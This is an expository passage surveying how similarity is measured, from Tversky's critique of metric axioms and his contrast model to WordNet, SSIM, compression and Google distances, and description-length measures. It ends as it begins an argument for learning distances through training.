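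Goodman was sceptical of this too. Psychologists can build orderly maps of colours or sounds from people's comparisons, but he argued that such maps create a measure of similarity as much as they record one. He thought there was no satisfactory way to specify the conditions of an "ordinary" judgement, and so nothing definite to check the laboratory results against. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single correct notion of similarity, but it matters less to an engineer, who can state exactly what people saw and what they were asked, and then test a measure against their answers.

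A statement of how similar two words are has to include the conditions of the comparison. A distance d(sunrise, sunset) that depends only on the two words is the same whether or not "sunbeam" is on the screen, so it can match the order students gave in one version of the experiment but not in both.

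## Do human judgements of similarity behave like a distance?

Even if the context never changed, a distance could match people's judgements of similarity only if those judgements obeyed the metric axioms. In the mid-1970s, most psychologists who modelled similarity assumed that they did. They represented items as points in a space and treated the distance between two points as the dissimilarity of the items. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky examined the metric axioms and found problems with each.

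### The axioms one at a time

A metric puts every item at distance zero from itself, so all items should be equally similar to themselves. Tversky calls this axiom minimality. He points out that when people judge whether two identical stimuli are the same, they are right more often for some stimuli than for others. In experiments where people name what they see, they give some items another item's name more often than the correct one. If we measure similarity by how often people make such errors, these items are more similar to something else than to themselves. But the errors could also come from a habit of guessing some names more than others, and Tversky calls minimality only "somewhat problematic".

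Tversky was more confident that symmetry fails. People say that North Korea is like China, but rarely that China is like North Korea. They also say that an ellipse is like a circle and that a son resembles his father. In each case, the referent (the thing they compare the other to) is the more prominent or typical of the two. Tversky claimed that this asymmetry is in people's judgements as well as their speech, and that they judge North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

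Tversky's counterexample to the triangle inequality used Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. The distance between Jamaica and Russia therefore seems greater than the other two distances combined, which would violate the inequality. In this example, people switch the basis of comparison from location to politics. If we compare the countries only by location, or only by politics, the problem disappears.

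Tversky warned that such examples do not strictly refute the triangle inequality, because a rating scale has no natural zero. If people rate the dissimilarity of Jamaica and Cuba at 2, Cuba and Russia at 3, and Jamaica and Russia at 10, the inequality fails because 2 + 3 is less than 10. Adding 5 to every rating gives 7, 8 and 15, and the inequality holds. He concluded only that theories of similarity should not be built on the triangle inequality.

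### Experiments on symmetry

In *Studies of Similarity* (1978), Tversky and his colleague Itamar Gati tested whether similarity judgements are symmetric, using 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent, such as the USA and Mexico. Of 69 Israeli students asked to choose between two phrases for each pair, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students rated how similar one country in each pair was to the other, from 1 to 20, with the order reversed between the groups. Ratings were on average 0.42 points higher when the less prominent country was compared to the more prominent one. Two groups of 23 rated difference instead, and their ratings were 0.63 points higher when the question was how different the more prominent country was from the other.

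They found the same with 16 pairs of geometric figures. In eight pairs, one figure was more prominent because it was more regular, and in the other eight because it was more complex. Two groups of about 67 students rated how similar the left figure was to the right one, with the positions swapped between groups. Ratings were 0.56 points higher when the more prominent figure was on the right.

Tversky also found asymmetry in people's mistakes. In an experiment he ran with Yoav Cohen, 32 people saw two block letters flash up on a noisy screen and said whether they were the same. One letter, the standard, stayed fixed for a series of trials. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard. Since people never had to name a letter, a preference for certain names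 can't explain the difference.

However, the asymmetries in ratings are small. A difference of 0.42 is about 2% of a scale from 1 to 20, and Tversky and Gati called their effects "relatively small". They compared distance models of similarity to the plane geometry that surveyors use over short distances, which works well even though the Earth is round.

Later researchers had trouble finding the asymmetry in ratings. Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, had 84 American students rate the similarity of pairs of countries and animals from 1 to 9. When the list contained only countries, the average rating was 5.48 with the more prominent country as the referent and 5.39 the other way round, which is not a reliable difference. There was also no reliable asymmetry in an experiment with 261 students and 30 pairs of words. The asymmetry appeared only when each person rated a pair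 in one direction and then immediately in the other. The averages were then 4.22 and 3.97, and 9 of 12 pairs differed in the direction Tversky predicted. Seeing the reversed question right away may have prompted people to change their answer.

Order can matter more when people compare relations. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017), about 50 people rated each comparison between two word pairs in each order, and some comparisons got significantly different ratings when the order changed. The paper suggests how this could happen with "angry : smile" and "exhausted : run". Someone who reads "angry : smile" first may think that anger puts people off smiling, just as exhaustion puts them off running. Someone who reads "exhausted : run" first may think that running causes exhaustion, while smiling doesn't cause anger.

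### The contrast model

Tversky proposed to represent each item by a set of features instead of a point. If A is the set of features of a, and B the set of features of b, then A∩B contains the features they share, and A−B contains those that only a has. A function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A),

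where θ, α and β are weights that are zero or more. Tversky assumed that when people judge how similar a is to b, they concentrate on a, so its own features count for more and α is greater than β. For example, a toy train is quite similar to a real train because a real train has most of its features. A real train is less similar to a toy train, because it has many features that the toy lacks.

To find the size of the asymmetry, we subtract the score for one direction from the score for the other. The shared features cancel, which leaves

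S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β)(f(B−A) − f(A−B)).

Now suppose f is additive, so that the measure of two separate sets of features taken together is the sum of their measures. Then f(B) = f(A∩B) + f(B−A), and f(A) = f(A∩B) + f(A−B). Subtracting these shows that f(B−A) − f(A−B) = f(B) − f(A), so

S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β)(f(B) − f(A)).

If α is greater than β, the less prominent item is more similar to the more prominent one than vice versa. If the weights are equal, or the items are equally prominent, the order makes no difference.

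Let a be North Korea and b be China, and suppose their common features measure 4, those of North Korea alone 1 and those of China alone 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the two scores are:

- North Korea to China: 4 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 6 = 2.9.
- China to North Korea: 4 − 0.5 × 6 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9.

The difference is 2, which matches (0.5 − 0.1) × (10 − 5).

The model includes some metrics as special cases. If θ = 0, α = β = 1 and every feature counts as 1, then −S(a,b) is the number of features that only one of the two items has, which is the Hamming distance between their lists of yes-or-no features.

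To see whether features predict similarity, Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of all 66 pairs of twelve vehicles, while another 40 people listed each vehicle's features. A simple count of the common and distinctive features correlated 0.72 with the ratings. When he gave more weight to features that more people had mentioned, the correlation rose to 0.87. The contrast model therefore predicts similarity fairly well, but people had to supply the features, and the model doesn't include a method for a computer to find them in a photograph or a sentence.

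### Similarity, difference and context

If similarity behaved like a distance, the more similar of two pairs would also be the less different. Tversky and Gati tested this with 20 sets of two pairs of countries, one pair better known than the other. One group of 30 students chose the more similar pair in each set, and another 30 chose the more different pair. In one set, 67% of the first group chose West and East Germany as more similar than Ceylon and Nepal, but 70% of the second group chose the two Germanys as more different. If the two questions were opposites, the two groups' percentages for the better-known pair would add up to 100. Over all 20 sets, the sum averaged 113.5. Tversky argued that shared features count for more when people judge similarity than when they judge difference, and that well-known countries have many shared and many distinctive features.

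He also found that similarity depends on what else is on offer. Two groups of 35 students chose the country most similar to Austria from three options, one of which differed between the groups:

| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

When Poland is in the set, it makes sense to group Austria with Sweden as non-communist countries. If Norway is there instead, Sweden and Norway form a Scandinavian pair, and Austria goes with Hungary. Tversky argues that features become more prominent when they help sort the items at hand.

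Some of this change might be ordinary vote-splitting, because Norway would take votes from Sweden even if nobody's sense of similarity had changed. An experiment with drawn faces is harder to explain that way. Two groups of 50 people chose the face most like a neutral one. When the options included a second smiling face, 44% chose the frowning face and 42% the original smiling face. When they included a second frowning face instead, 12% chose the original frowning face and 80% the smiling face. If each person had a fixed ranking, at least 44% would rank the original frowning face above the original smiling one, and at least 80% would rank them the other way round. These shares add up to 124%, so fixed rankings could explain the result only if the two groups happened to differ a lot.

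### In defence of distance

People report similarities, so anyone who wants to test the triangle inequality has to convert them into distances. The American psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a rule for this in 1987. He studied generalisation, the tendency to respond to a new stimulus as one has learned to respond to an old one. He used multidimensional scaling, a method that places stimuli in a space so that the distances between them fit the data as well as possible. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, report that generalisation falls off almost exponentially with distance in that space. In its simplest form, the law is

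s(x, y) = e^(−d(x, y)).

Under the law, similarity data can look non-metric even when the underlying distances are metric. Take three items on a line at 0, 1 and 2. Neighbouring items have a similarity of 0.37, and the two end items have a similarity of 0.14. If a researcher used 1 divided by similarity as the distance, the two short distances would be 2.7 each, for a total of 5.4, but the distance between the ends would be 7.4, so the triangle inequality would seem to fail. The correct conversion is the negative logarithm, which recovers the original distances of 1, 1 and 2.

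Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, used Shepard's law to turn the triangle inequality into a test for similarities. Since adding distances corresponds to multiplying similarities, the inequality becomes

s(x, z) ≥ s(x, y) · s(y, z).

They had people rate pairs from 1 to 9 and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41.4% of 191 people violated the rule, compared with the 25% expected from random ratings. Violations were significantly more common than expected from random ratings for 4 of 19 sets of countries and 10 of 21 other sets, such as a razor, a knife and a fork.

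The evidence for countries is weak, though. The researchers had picked sets that seemed likely to violate the triangle inequality. When they left out ratings that made a violation impossible, only three country sets remained significant, which was no longer clearly more than chance. The rescaling also turns the lowest rating into a similarity of 0, which under Shepard's law means an infinite distance, so someone who rated Jamaica and Russia 1 and the other two pairs 2 would count as violating the inequality.

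The test also depends on how similarity falls with distance. If similarity were e^(−d²) instead, items at 0, 1 and 2 would have a similarity of 0.37 for each neighbouring pair and 0.02 for the outer pair. They would fail the test even though they lie on a line, because 0.02 is less than 0.37 × 0.37, which is 0.14. Yearsley and colleagues note that this formula seems to apply only when people have had long practice with items that are easy to confuse.

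Shepard's law can't explain asymmetry, because e^(−d) is the same in both directions. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 that asymmetry often comes from bias towards individual items, while the similarity underneath is symmetric. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, gives the formula, which Eric Holman had proposed in 1979:

p(i, j) = F[s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j)].

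Here p is the observed score, s is a symmetric similarity, r and c are biases of individual items, and F is any increasing function. For example, people might choose a familiar country as an answer more often, whatever they are comparing it with.

The contrast model has the same form when f is additive. Replacing f(A−B) with f(A) − f(A∩B), and f(B−A) with f(B) − f(A∩B), gives

S(a,b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B).

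The first term is symmetric, and each of the others depends on one item. For North Korea and China, this gives 6.4 − 2.5 − 1 = 2.9, as before. We therefore can't tell from asymmetric ratings whether people compare sets of features or points in a space. Both accounts also rule out circular patterns, in which a is more similar to b than b is to a, and the same holds for b to c and for c to a. Johannesson notes that Nosofsky discussed some asymmetries that bias can't explain.

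Johannesson tested a simpler version, with one prominence value per item, on six people who each rated all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries. Its average relative error was 0.043, compared with 0.154 for a model that used the average of the two directions. But when he fitted the models to only some of the ratings and used them to predict all 72, the advantage disappeared once more than about 15 ratings were missing. The simpler version may therefore have fitted better partly because it was fitting noise.

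### Adding direction to embeddings

The L2 distance between embeddings is always symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, however the model is trained. Cosine similarity is also symmetric. If a model gives each country one vector, comparing North Korea to China therefore gives the same score as comparing China to North Korea under either measure.

Some asymmetries can arise even when the similarity score is the same in both directions. Tversky mentions that "leopard" makes people think of "tiger" more often than the reverse. Nearest neighbours in a metric space can behave this way too. For points at 0, 2 and 3 on a line, the nearest neighbour of 0 is 2, but the nearest neighbour of 2 is 3. If Nosofsky is right, an engineer could capture many of the remaining asymmetries by storing one or two extra numbers with each embedding.

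Another approach shifts every comparison by the same vector z, so that the distance from i to j is ‖xᵢ − xⱼ + z‖. With items at 0 and 3 on a line and z = 1, the distance is 2 from the first to the second and 4 from the second to the first. *A Unified Unfolding and Slide-Vector Model for Asymmetric Dissimilarities via Clustered Lasso* (2026) argues that one shared vector may be too restrictive, and proposes a compromise between that and a separate vector for each item.

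In *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, Berkeley researchers Kaushik and Thompson (2024) represented each country by many vectors instead of one. They had ChatGPT write 50 phrases about each country and used BERT, an earlier language model, to turn each phrase into an embedding. To get the distance from country X to country Y, they measured the distance from each X phrase to its nearest Y phrase and took the largest, which is called the directed Hausdorff distance. If X has points at 0 and 10 and Y has one point at 0, the distance from X to Y is 10, but the distance from Y to X is 0. The distance from a country with a wide range of features to a simpler one can therefore be larger than the distance in the other direction.

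This measure predicted the asymmetries in ratings from 198 people better than an earlier method that turns the similarity of two vectors into a probability by comparing it with the similarities to all the other countries. However, each ordered pair had only about 11 ratings, very few for measuring such small effects. The results also depended on the prompt. Phrases describing everything great about a country predicted the asymmetries best, while general descriptions matched overall similarity better.

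Kaushik and Thompson say their measure can also account for violations of the triangle inequality, but the directed Hausdorff distance always obeys it. From any phrase in X, we can step to the nearest phrase in Y and then to the phrase in Z nearest to that, so the distance from X to Z can't exceed the distance from X to Y plus the distance from Y to Z. Any violations the model predicts must come from how it converts distances into similarities.

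Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, built the contrast model into neural networks. The last layer of a classifier usually compares an item's vector x with a learned vector for each class by taking their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Their version also learns a list of feature vectors. An item has a feature if the dot product of x with that feature vector is positive, and a larger product means it has the feature more strongly. The layer adds up the common features and the distinctive features, then combines the totals using learned values of θ, α and β. In the trained networks, α was greater than β, as Tversky had assumed for people.

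The new layer raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on photographs of birds from 36.0% to 44.9% when the rest of the network stayed fixed. When the whole pretrained network was trained, accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 83.7%. GPT-2, a small language model, predicted text better with the new layers when trained from scratch, but slightly worse in one test that started from its published weights. These experiments show that networks can learn with Tversky's formula, but they didn't test whether the networks agree with people's similarity ratings.

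Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) addressed Tversky's findings on context in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*. Their model predicts which of three images is the odd one out, given a fourth image as context. It computes the similarity of two embeddings x and y as xᵀA_c y, where the matrix A_c depends on the context image and determines which directions count most. In one example, the three images show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, the model picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When the context is a deer, it picks the canoe, as people did. Using context improved accuracy by up to 15%. The scores are still symmetric, but Born and colleagues suggest adding Tversky's asymmetry for tasks where people compare images with a reference.

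## How far have hand-written definitions of semantic distance come?

Tversky's contrast model predicted people's similarity ratings of vehicles well, but only after 40 people had listed the vehicles' features. A formula that a computer can apply by itself has to get its features from somewhere else. Researchers have tried dictionaries, statistics of small image patches, file compression and counts of web pages.

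### Words in a hierarchy

WordNet is a database of English that researchers at Princeton University compiled by hand. It groups words into concepts and links each concept to more general ones, so that "nickel" and "dime" both lead up to "coin". The simplest distance between two concepts is the number of links on the shortest path between them.

Path length is a metric on concepts, but a word can stand for several concepts. The usual rule defines the distance between two words as the distance between their closest senses, which breaks the triangle inequality. "Horse" is slang for heroin, so it is close to both "pony" and "heroin", which are far from each other. Links also span very unequal differences in meaning. In WordNet, "rabbit ears" is one link from "television antenna", and "phytoplankton" is also one link from "living thing".

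The computational linguist Philip Resnik proposed a way around uneven links in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (1995). He scored two concepts by how rare their most specific shared category is:

sim(a, b) = the largest value of −log₂ p(c) over all concepts c that include both a and b.

Here p(c) is the probability that a noun in ordinary text is an instance of c. Resnik estimated it from a million-word collection of American English, counting each "dime" as an instance of "dime", "coin" and every concept above them. A very general concept has a high probability, so sharing it adds little to the score.

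His later article *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (1999) works through "doctor" and "nurse". A doctor can be a physician or someone with a Ph.D., and a nurse can be a health worker or a nanny. The two medical senses share the concept "health professional", which covers about one noun in 460 and scores 8.84. The other three combinations share only "person", which covers one noun in four and scores 2.0. The similarity of the two words is the highest of these scores.

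To test the measure, Resnik used an earlier study in which 38 students rated how similar pairs of nouns were in meaning, from 0 to 4. On the 28 pairs that WordNet covered, the correlation with the students' average ratings was 0.66 for path length and 0.79 for information content. Ten computer scientists who rated the same pairs had an average correlation of 0.90 with the students, which is roughly the best that could be expected of a formula. The scores for single pairs show where the measures go wrong. Path-length scores here are 30 minus the number of links, or 0 for unconnected pairs.

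| Pair | Students' rating | Path-length score | Information content |
|---|---|---|---|
| car and automobile | 3.92 | 30 | 8.04 |
| furnace and stove | 3.11 | 23 | 1.71 |
| bird and crane | 2.97 | 27 | 9.31 |
| brother and monk | 2.82 | 24 | 2.97 |
| journey and car | 1.16 | 0 | 0.00 |
| lad and wizard | 0.42 | 26 | 2.97 |

"Car" and "automobile" are the same concept in WordNet, but information content rates them as less similar than "bird" and "crane" because people write about birds less often than cars. It also gives "brother" and "monk" the same score as "lad" and "wizard". Both measures rate "furnace" and "stove" as less similar than "lad" and "wizard", so that error comes from the hierarchy.

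Resnik also found that "tobacco" scored 8.26 with "horse" but 7.63 with "alcohol", again because "horse" can mean heroin. He suggested adding up the shared concepts, each weighted by its relevance. "Narcotic" would have a low weight in everyday use and a high one in an article about drug dealers. Something outside the hierarchy has to supply these weights, which is Goodman's problem again. The negative logarithm of path length did better than information content on the students' pairs and worse on a larger set.

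Path length and information content don't apply to whole sentences, because sentences have no place in the hierarchy. A program could match up the nouns in two sentences and average their scores, but this method could not distinguish "The drug is now safe" from "The drug is not safe", because both contain the same noun.

### Patches of an image

Nobody has compiled a WordNet for pixels, so hand-written image measures start from local patterns of brightness. The best known is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004. It compares small windows at the same position in two pictures and averages the results. For two windows x and y,

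SSIM(x, y) = [2m(x)m(y) + c₁] · [2cov(x, y) + c₂] / ([m(x)² + m(y)² + c₁] · [v(x) + v(y) + c₂]),

where m is the mean brightness, v is the variance, and cov is the covariance, which is high when the two windows are bright and dark in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the formula stable when the other terms are near zero. For pixel values between 0 and 1 they are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009. Identical windows score 1.

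Suppose a window has eight pixels that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 keeps the stripes, while setting every pixel to 0.5 removes them. Both edits change each pixel by 0.1, so both results are at an L2 distance of 0.28 from the original. SSIM gives 0.98 for the brighter stripes and 0.08 for the plain grey, which is much closer to how a person would judge them.

But SSIM doesn't handle shifts. Shifting the black and white stripes from the first section by one pixel makes the covariance negative, and the score falls almost to −1, the lowest possible. Uniform grey scores about 0, so SSIM also puts the grey row closer to the stripes than the shifted stripes are. A change of viewpoint causes the same problem on a larger scale. In two photos of a bridge taken from opposite banks, windows at the same position show different parts of the bridge.

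Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, took a different approach, borrowed from a program for compressing images. Their linear autoregressive similarity index (LASI) describes each pixel by a list of weights for predicting pixel values from neighbouring ones. A program reads the picture row by row. At pixel i, it looks for the weights w that would best have predicted the earlier pixels from their own neighbours, by minimising

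the sum over all earlier pixels j of ω^ℓ(i,j) · (nⱼ · w − xⱼ)².

Here xⱼ is the value of pixel j, nⱼ is the list of its nearest earlier neighbours, and ℓ(i, j) is the distance between pixels i and j in the picture. Severo and colleagues set ω to 0.8, so nearby pixels count for more. The LASI distance between two pictures is the L2 distance between their weights at each position, averaged over all positions. The method needs no training data, because it solves for the weights separately for each picture.

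Suppose we predict each pixel in the striped and grey rows only from its left neighbour. In the black and white stripes, a white pixel always has a black one to its right, so the best weight is 0. The best weight is also 0 for the shifted stripes, so the distance between the two striped rows is zero. In the grey row, every pixel equals its neighbour, so the best weight is 1 and the row is far from both striped rows. LASI still compares weights at the same position, though, so moving an object across a picture changes the distance.

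Severo and colleagues compared LASI with LPIPS, a learned distance that uses the internal features of an image classifier. People had already judged which of two altered 64-by-64-pixel patches looked closer to an original, and each measure was scored by the average share of people who agreed with its choice. Averaged over six kinds of alteration, LASI scored 68.4%, LPIPS without training on human judgements 69.4% and L2 63.2%. Two randomly chosen people agreed 73.7% of the time. LASI, a formula with no training, therefore came within a point of a neural network, but Severo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result extends beyond small patches.

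Learned measures have also improved since. On a different set of forced-choice tests in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), LPIPS scored 69.5, a later learned distance called DreamSim scored 72.9, and the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scored 77.9. Researchers may now train interpretable measures too. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) reports that its interpretable, learned measure consistently beats hand-written ones and is competitive with deep networks.

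### The shortest program

A more ambitious idea is to define one distance for every kind of file. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a file x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it gets y as input. If x is a copy of y with small changes, K(x | y) is small, because the program only has to describe the changes. The information distance between two files is the length of the shortest program that turns each into the other. Up to a small error, it is

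E(x, y) = max{K(x | y), K(y | x)}.

This works very well for the shifted stripes. Even if the rows were a million pixels long and every pixel had flipped, a program of a few dozen bits could turn one row into the other by swapping black and white.

*The Similarity Metric* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2004) builds on a theorem that information distance, E, is universal. For every distance D in a broad class called admissible, there is a constant c such that E(x, y) ≤ D(x, y) + c for all x and y. So if two files are close by any admissible distance, they are about as close, or closer, by information distance. This is because D is admissible only if D(x, y) is the length of some program that turns x into y and back, and E(x, y) is the length of the shortest such program.

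Hamming distance fits into this class once we express it as a program length. A program can turn one n-bit string into another that differs in d places by listing those places. Li and colleagues give the length of this program as 2 log n + 4 log log n + 2 + d log n bits, using base-2 logarithms. For strings of a million bits that differ in three places, the information distance is therefore at most about 119 bits plus a constant.

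The "universal" distance does not cover semantic closeness. Li and colleagues' definition of an admissible distance allows at most 2^k files within distance k of any given file. If a distance put all photographs of one bridge within 20 bits of each other, there could be only about a million of them. Far more photographs of the bridge are possible, since each could have different random noise in its pixels. An admissible distance has to count every difference between two files, even though a semantic distance should ignore most of them.

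Raw information distance also depends on length. The bacteria *H. influenzae* and *E. coli* are closely related, but their genomes have about 1.9 million and 4.8 million base pairs. A program that turns the shorter genome into the longer one has to supply most of the longer one, so information distance would put *H. influenzae* closer to an unrelated species with a short genome than to *E. coli*. Li and colleagues therefore divide the distance by the larger of K(x) and K(y), which gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1.

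No program can compute K for every file. If one existed, we could use it in a short program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first one with K above a million. This program would be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or less can print, which is a contradiction. We can find shorter and shorter programs for a file, but in general we can't know when we have found the shortest.

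### Compression as a stand-in

Ordinary compression programs give an upper limit on K, because a compressed file together with the program that unpacks it will reproduce the original. Cilibrasi and Vitányi, in *The Google Similarity Distance* (2007), describe the resulting normalised compression distance:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the length after compression and xy is the two files joined end to end. If y repeats much of x, the joined file is barely longer than one file alone, and the distance is small.

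*An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) illustrates normalized compression distance with three short strings. "ababa" and "babab" compress to 4 bytes each and to 5 together, so their distance is (5 − 4)/4 = 0.25. "abcefg" compresses to 5 bytes alone and to 8 together with "ababa", so their distance is (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80.

Standard compressors such as gzip replace repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies. After "The drug is now safe", a compressor can build nearly all of "The drug is not safe" from copies. It can copy almost nothing for "The medicine no longer poses a danger", though that sentence means nearly the same as the first. To save any space there, the compressor would need the information that medicines are drugs, which neither sentence contains.

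NCD depends little on meaning, as one of its best-known successes shows. Li and colleagues used it to compare translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 52 languages, and the resulting family tree largely matched linguists' views. The translations all have the same meaning, so a semantic distance would have put them at nearly zero from each other. NCD could sort them into families because related languages share spellings.

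NCD also has less theoretical support than information distance. *Similarity of Objects and the Meaning of Words* warns that results proved for information distance, which can't be computed, may not hold for NCD, which stands in for it. gzip finds repeats only within about the last 32 kilobytes, so two longer files can look unrelated even if they are identical. For images, results also depend on how the images are combined. Hurwitz and colleagues found that placing handwritten digits end to end gave very poor results in a classification test, while adding them pixel by pixel gave an accuracy of up to 88%.

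A language model can act as a compressor, since good predictions of the next word allow shorter codes, and it might assign "medicine" a higher probability after "drug". But Hurwitz and colleagues report that models that compress text better don't reliably classify it better when used for NCD. One possible reason is that two texts joined end to end are too unlike the text the model was trained on. Such a compressor would also get its information about meaning from training data rather than from a hand-written definition.

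Even with a perfect compressor, the normalized compression distance (NCD) between two photographs of the same thing can be high, as Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2024) show in *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding*. They took two pictures of the same ink print that differed only in the texture of the paper, and estimated that the NCD would be 97.1%, close to the value for unrelated pictures.

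The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose the print takes S bits to describe and the texture of each sheet takes R bits. Each picture then compresses to S + R bits, and the two together to S + 2R, because the print needs describing only once. The distance is

((S + 2R) − (S + R)) / (S + R) = R / (S + R).

If the print takes 10,000 bits and the texture 990,000, the distance is 0.99. At higher resolution, the texture takes more bits while the print takes about the same number, so the distance approaches 1. The formula weights every bit equally, but a person looking at the pictures would ignore the texture.

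### Counting web pages

Cilibrasi and Vitányi pointed out that compression can only compare objects a computer holds in full, such as a genome or a novel. It can't compare "home" and "red", whose meanings come from how people use the words. They therefore kept the formula for NCD but replaced the compressor with a search engine. If f(x) is the number of web pages that contain the word x, and N is a fixed total, the code length of x is log(N / f(x)), so common words get short codes. The code length for a pair of words depends in the same way on f(x, y), the number of pages that contain both. Putting these lengths into the formula for NCD gives the normalised Google distance:

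NGD(x, y) = log(a / f(x, y)) / log(N / b),

where a is the larger and b the smaller of f(x) and f(y).

In April 2013, Google returned 130 million pages for "Shakespeare", 26 million for "Macbeth" and 20.8 million for both. We can estimate N by multiplying the estimated 25.27 billion pages Google had indexed by a rough guess of 1,000 search terms per page. In base 2, the top of the fraction is log(130/20.8) = 2.64 and the bottom is log(25.27 trillion / 26 million) = 19.89, so the distance is 0.13, which is small even though the spelling of the two words doesn't suggest they are related.

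The distance depends on the choice of N. The distance between "Shakespeare" and "Macbeth" would be 0.27 if N were only the number of pages. Cilibrasi and Vitányi say their results were generally insensitive to this choice. They also found that the distance between "horse" and "rider" fell only from 0.460 to 0.443 when Google's index nearly doubled.

In a broader test of the measure, a classifier learned to sort words into 100 randomly chosen WordNet categories using only their Google distances to other words. Its results matched WordNet 87% of the time on average, so the web pages supplied much of the knowledge that experts had put into WordNet by hand.

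However, words that occur together need not be similar. Resnik notes that cars are more closely related to gasoline than to bicycles, but more similar to bicycles. Cilibrasi and Vitányi acknowledge that their distance often puts opposites such as "true" and "false" close together. It is also not a metric, because two different words that always appear on the same pages have distance zero, and two words that never share a page are infinitely far apart, even if both are close to a third. It is of little use for new sentences, since a sentence that isn't on the web has no page count.

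### Comparing descriptions

Achille and colleagues tried to keep the idea of description length while ignoring noise. Their method describes each picture in ordinary language, within a limit on length, and checks how well each description fits the other picture. Let h₁ and h₂ be the best descriptions of pictures x₁ and x₂ that take at most C bits, and let ℓ(x | h) = −log p(x | h), which is high when description h fits x badly. In a simplified form with one description per picture, the distance at length C is

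d(C) = ½ [ℓ(x₁ | h₂) − ℓ(x₁ | h₁) + ℓ(x₂ | h₁) − ℓ(x₂ | h₂)].

Achille and colleagues compare a picture of a small red Fiat in an alley with one of a red Ferrari in the open. When the allowed description length C is small, the best description of both is a phrase such as "a red car", so the distance d(C) is zero. At 36 bits the best descriptions are "Red Fiat 500 car" and "A Ferrari", and neither fits the other picture well. To get a single number, they add up d(C) over all lengths up to a fairly small limit. Two pictures are therefore similar if it takes a long description to tell them apart. The limit keeps descriptions too short to include details such as the texture of paper.

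Achille and colleagues prove that we can't avoid relying on English by allowing any program as a description, because the distance between any two pictures would then be zero. If the descriptions are expressive enough, one of them is "search through all the other descriptions and use the best", which is optimal for every picture. To get a useful distance, someone has to restrict the descriptions, and Achille and colleagues argue that no restriction is uniquely correct.

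The choice of description can also determine which aspect of the pictures is compared. One test used a photograph of Notre-Dame, a painting of Notre-Dame made of small dots, and a painting of a boat in the same style. When the descriptions were of content, the two pictures of Notre-Dame were closer to each other than the two paintings were. Descriptions of style reversed this order.

Achille and colleagues tested their distance against human ratings of similarity, using rank correlation. On pairs of images it scored 0.81, compared with 0.72 for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. On seven sets of sentence pairs it averaged 0.67, about the same as CLIP but below SimCSE's 0.76. SimCSE is a model trained to produce sentence embeddings.

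The formula may not be the main reason for the result on images. An earlier method that used the same captioning model with a simpler formula also scored 0.81. Both methods rely on that model, LLaVA, to measure how well a description fits a picture, an ability LLaVA learned from large collections of images and text.

Hand-written definitions have therefore run into one of three limits. Path length and SSIM are easy to compute, but path length works only for words in a hierarchy, and SSIM only for pictures that line up. Information distance covers every file, but nobody can compute it, and it counts differences that don't affect meaning. Google distance and description length come closer to meaning, but their information about meaning comes from web pages or a trained model, and the formula only specifies how to use it.

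## How does training produce a distance, and why hand the task to it?

Cilibrasi and Vitányi chose the formula that turns page counts into Google distance. In training, examples also help determine the formula. Engineers start with a function f that contains thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. They collect pairs of items that belong together, and a program adjusts the numbers until f gives the two items in each pair nearby vectors. The engineers don't have to state what the items in a pair have in common.

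### The argument for delegation

The argument for leaving the definition to training has four steps:

1. People recognise semantic closeness in cases they can't define.
2. Engineers can collect such cases in bulk.
3. A trained function can extend the cases to new items.
4. Researchers can test the function on judgements it has not seen.

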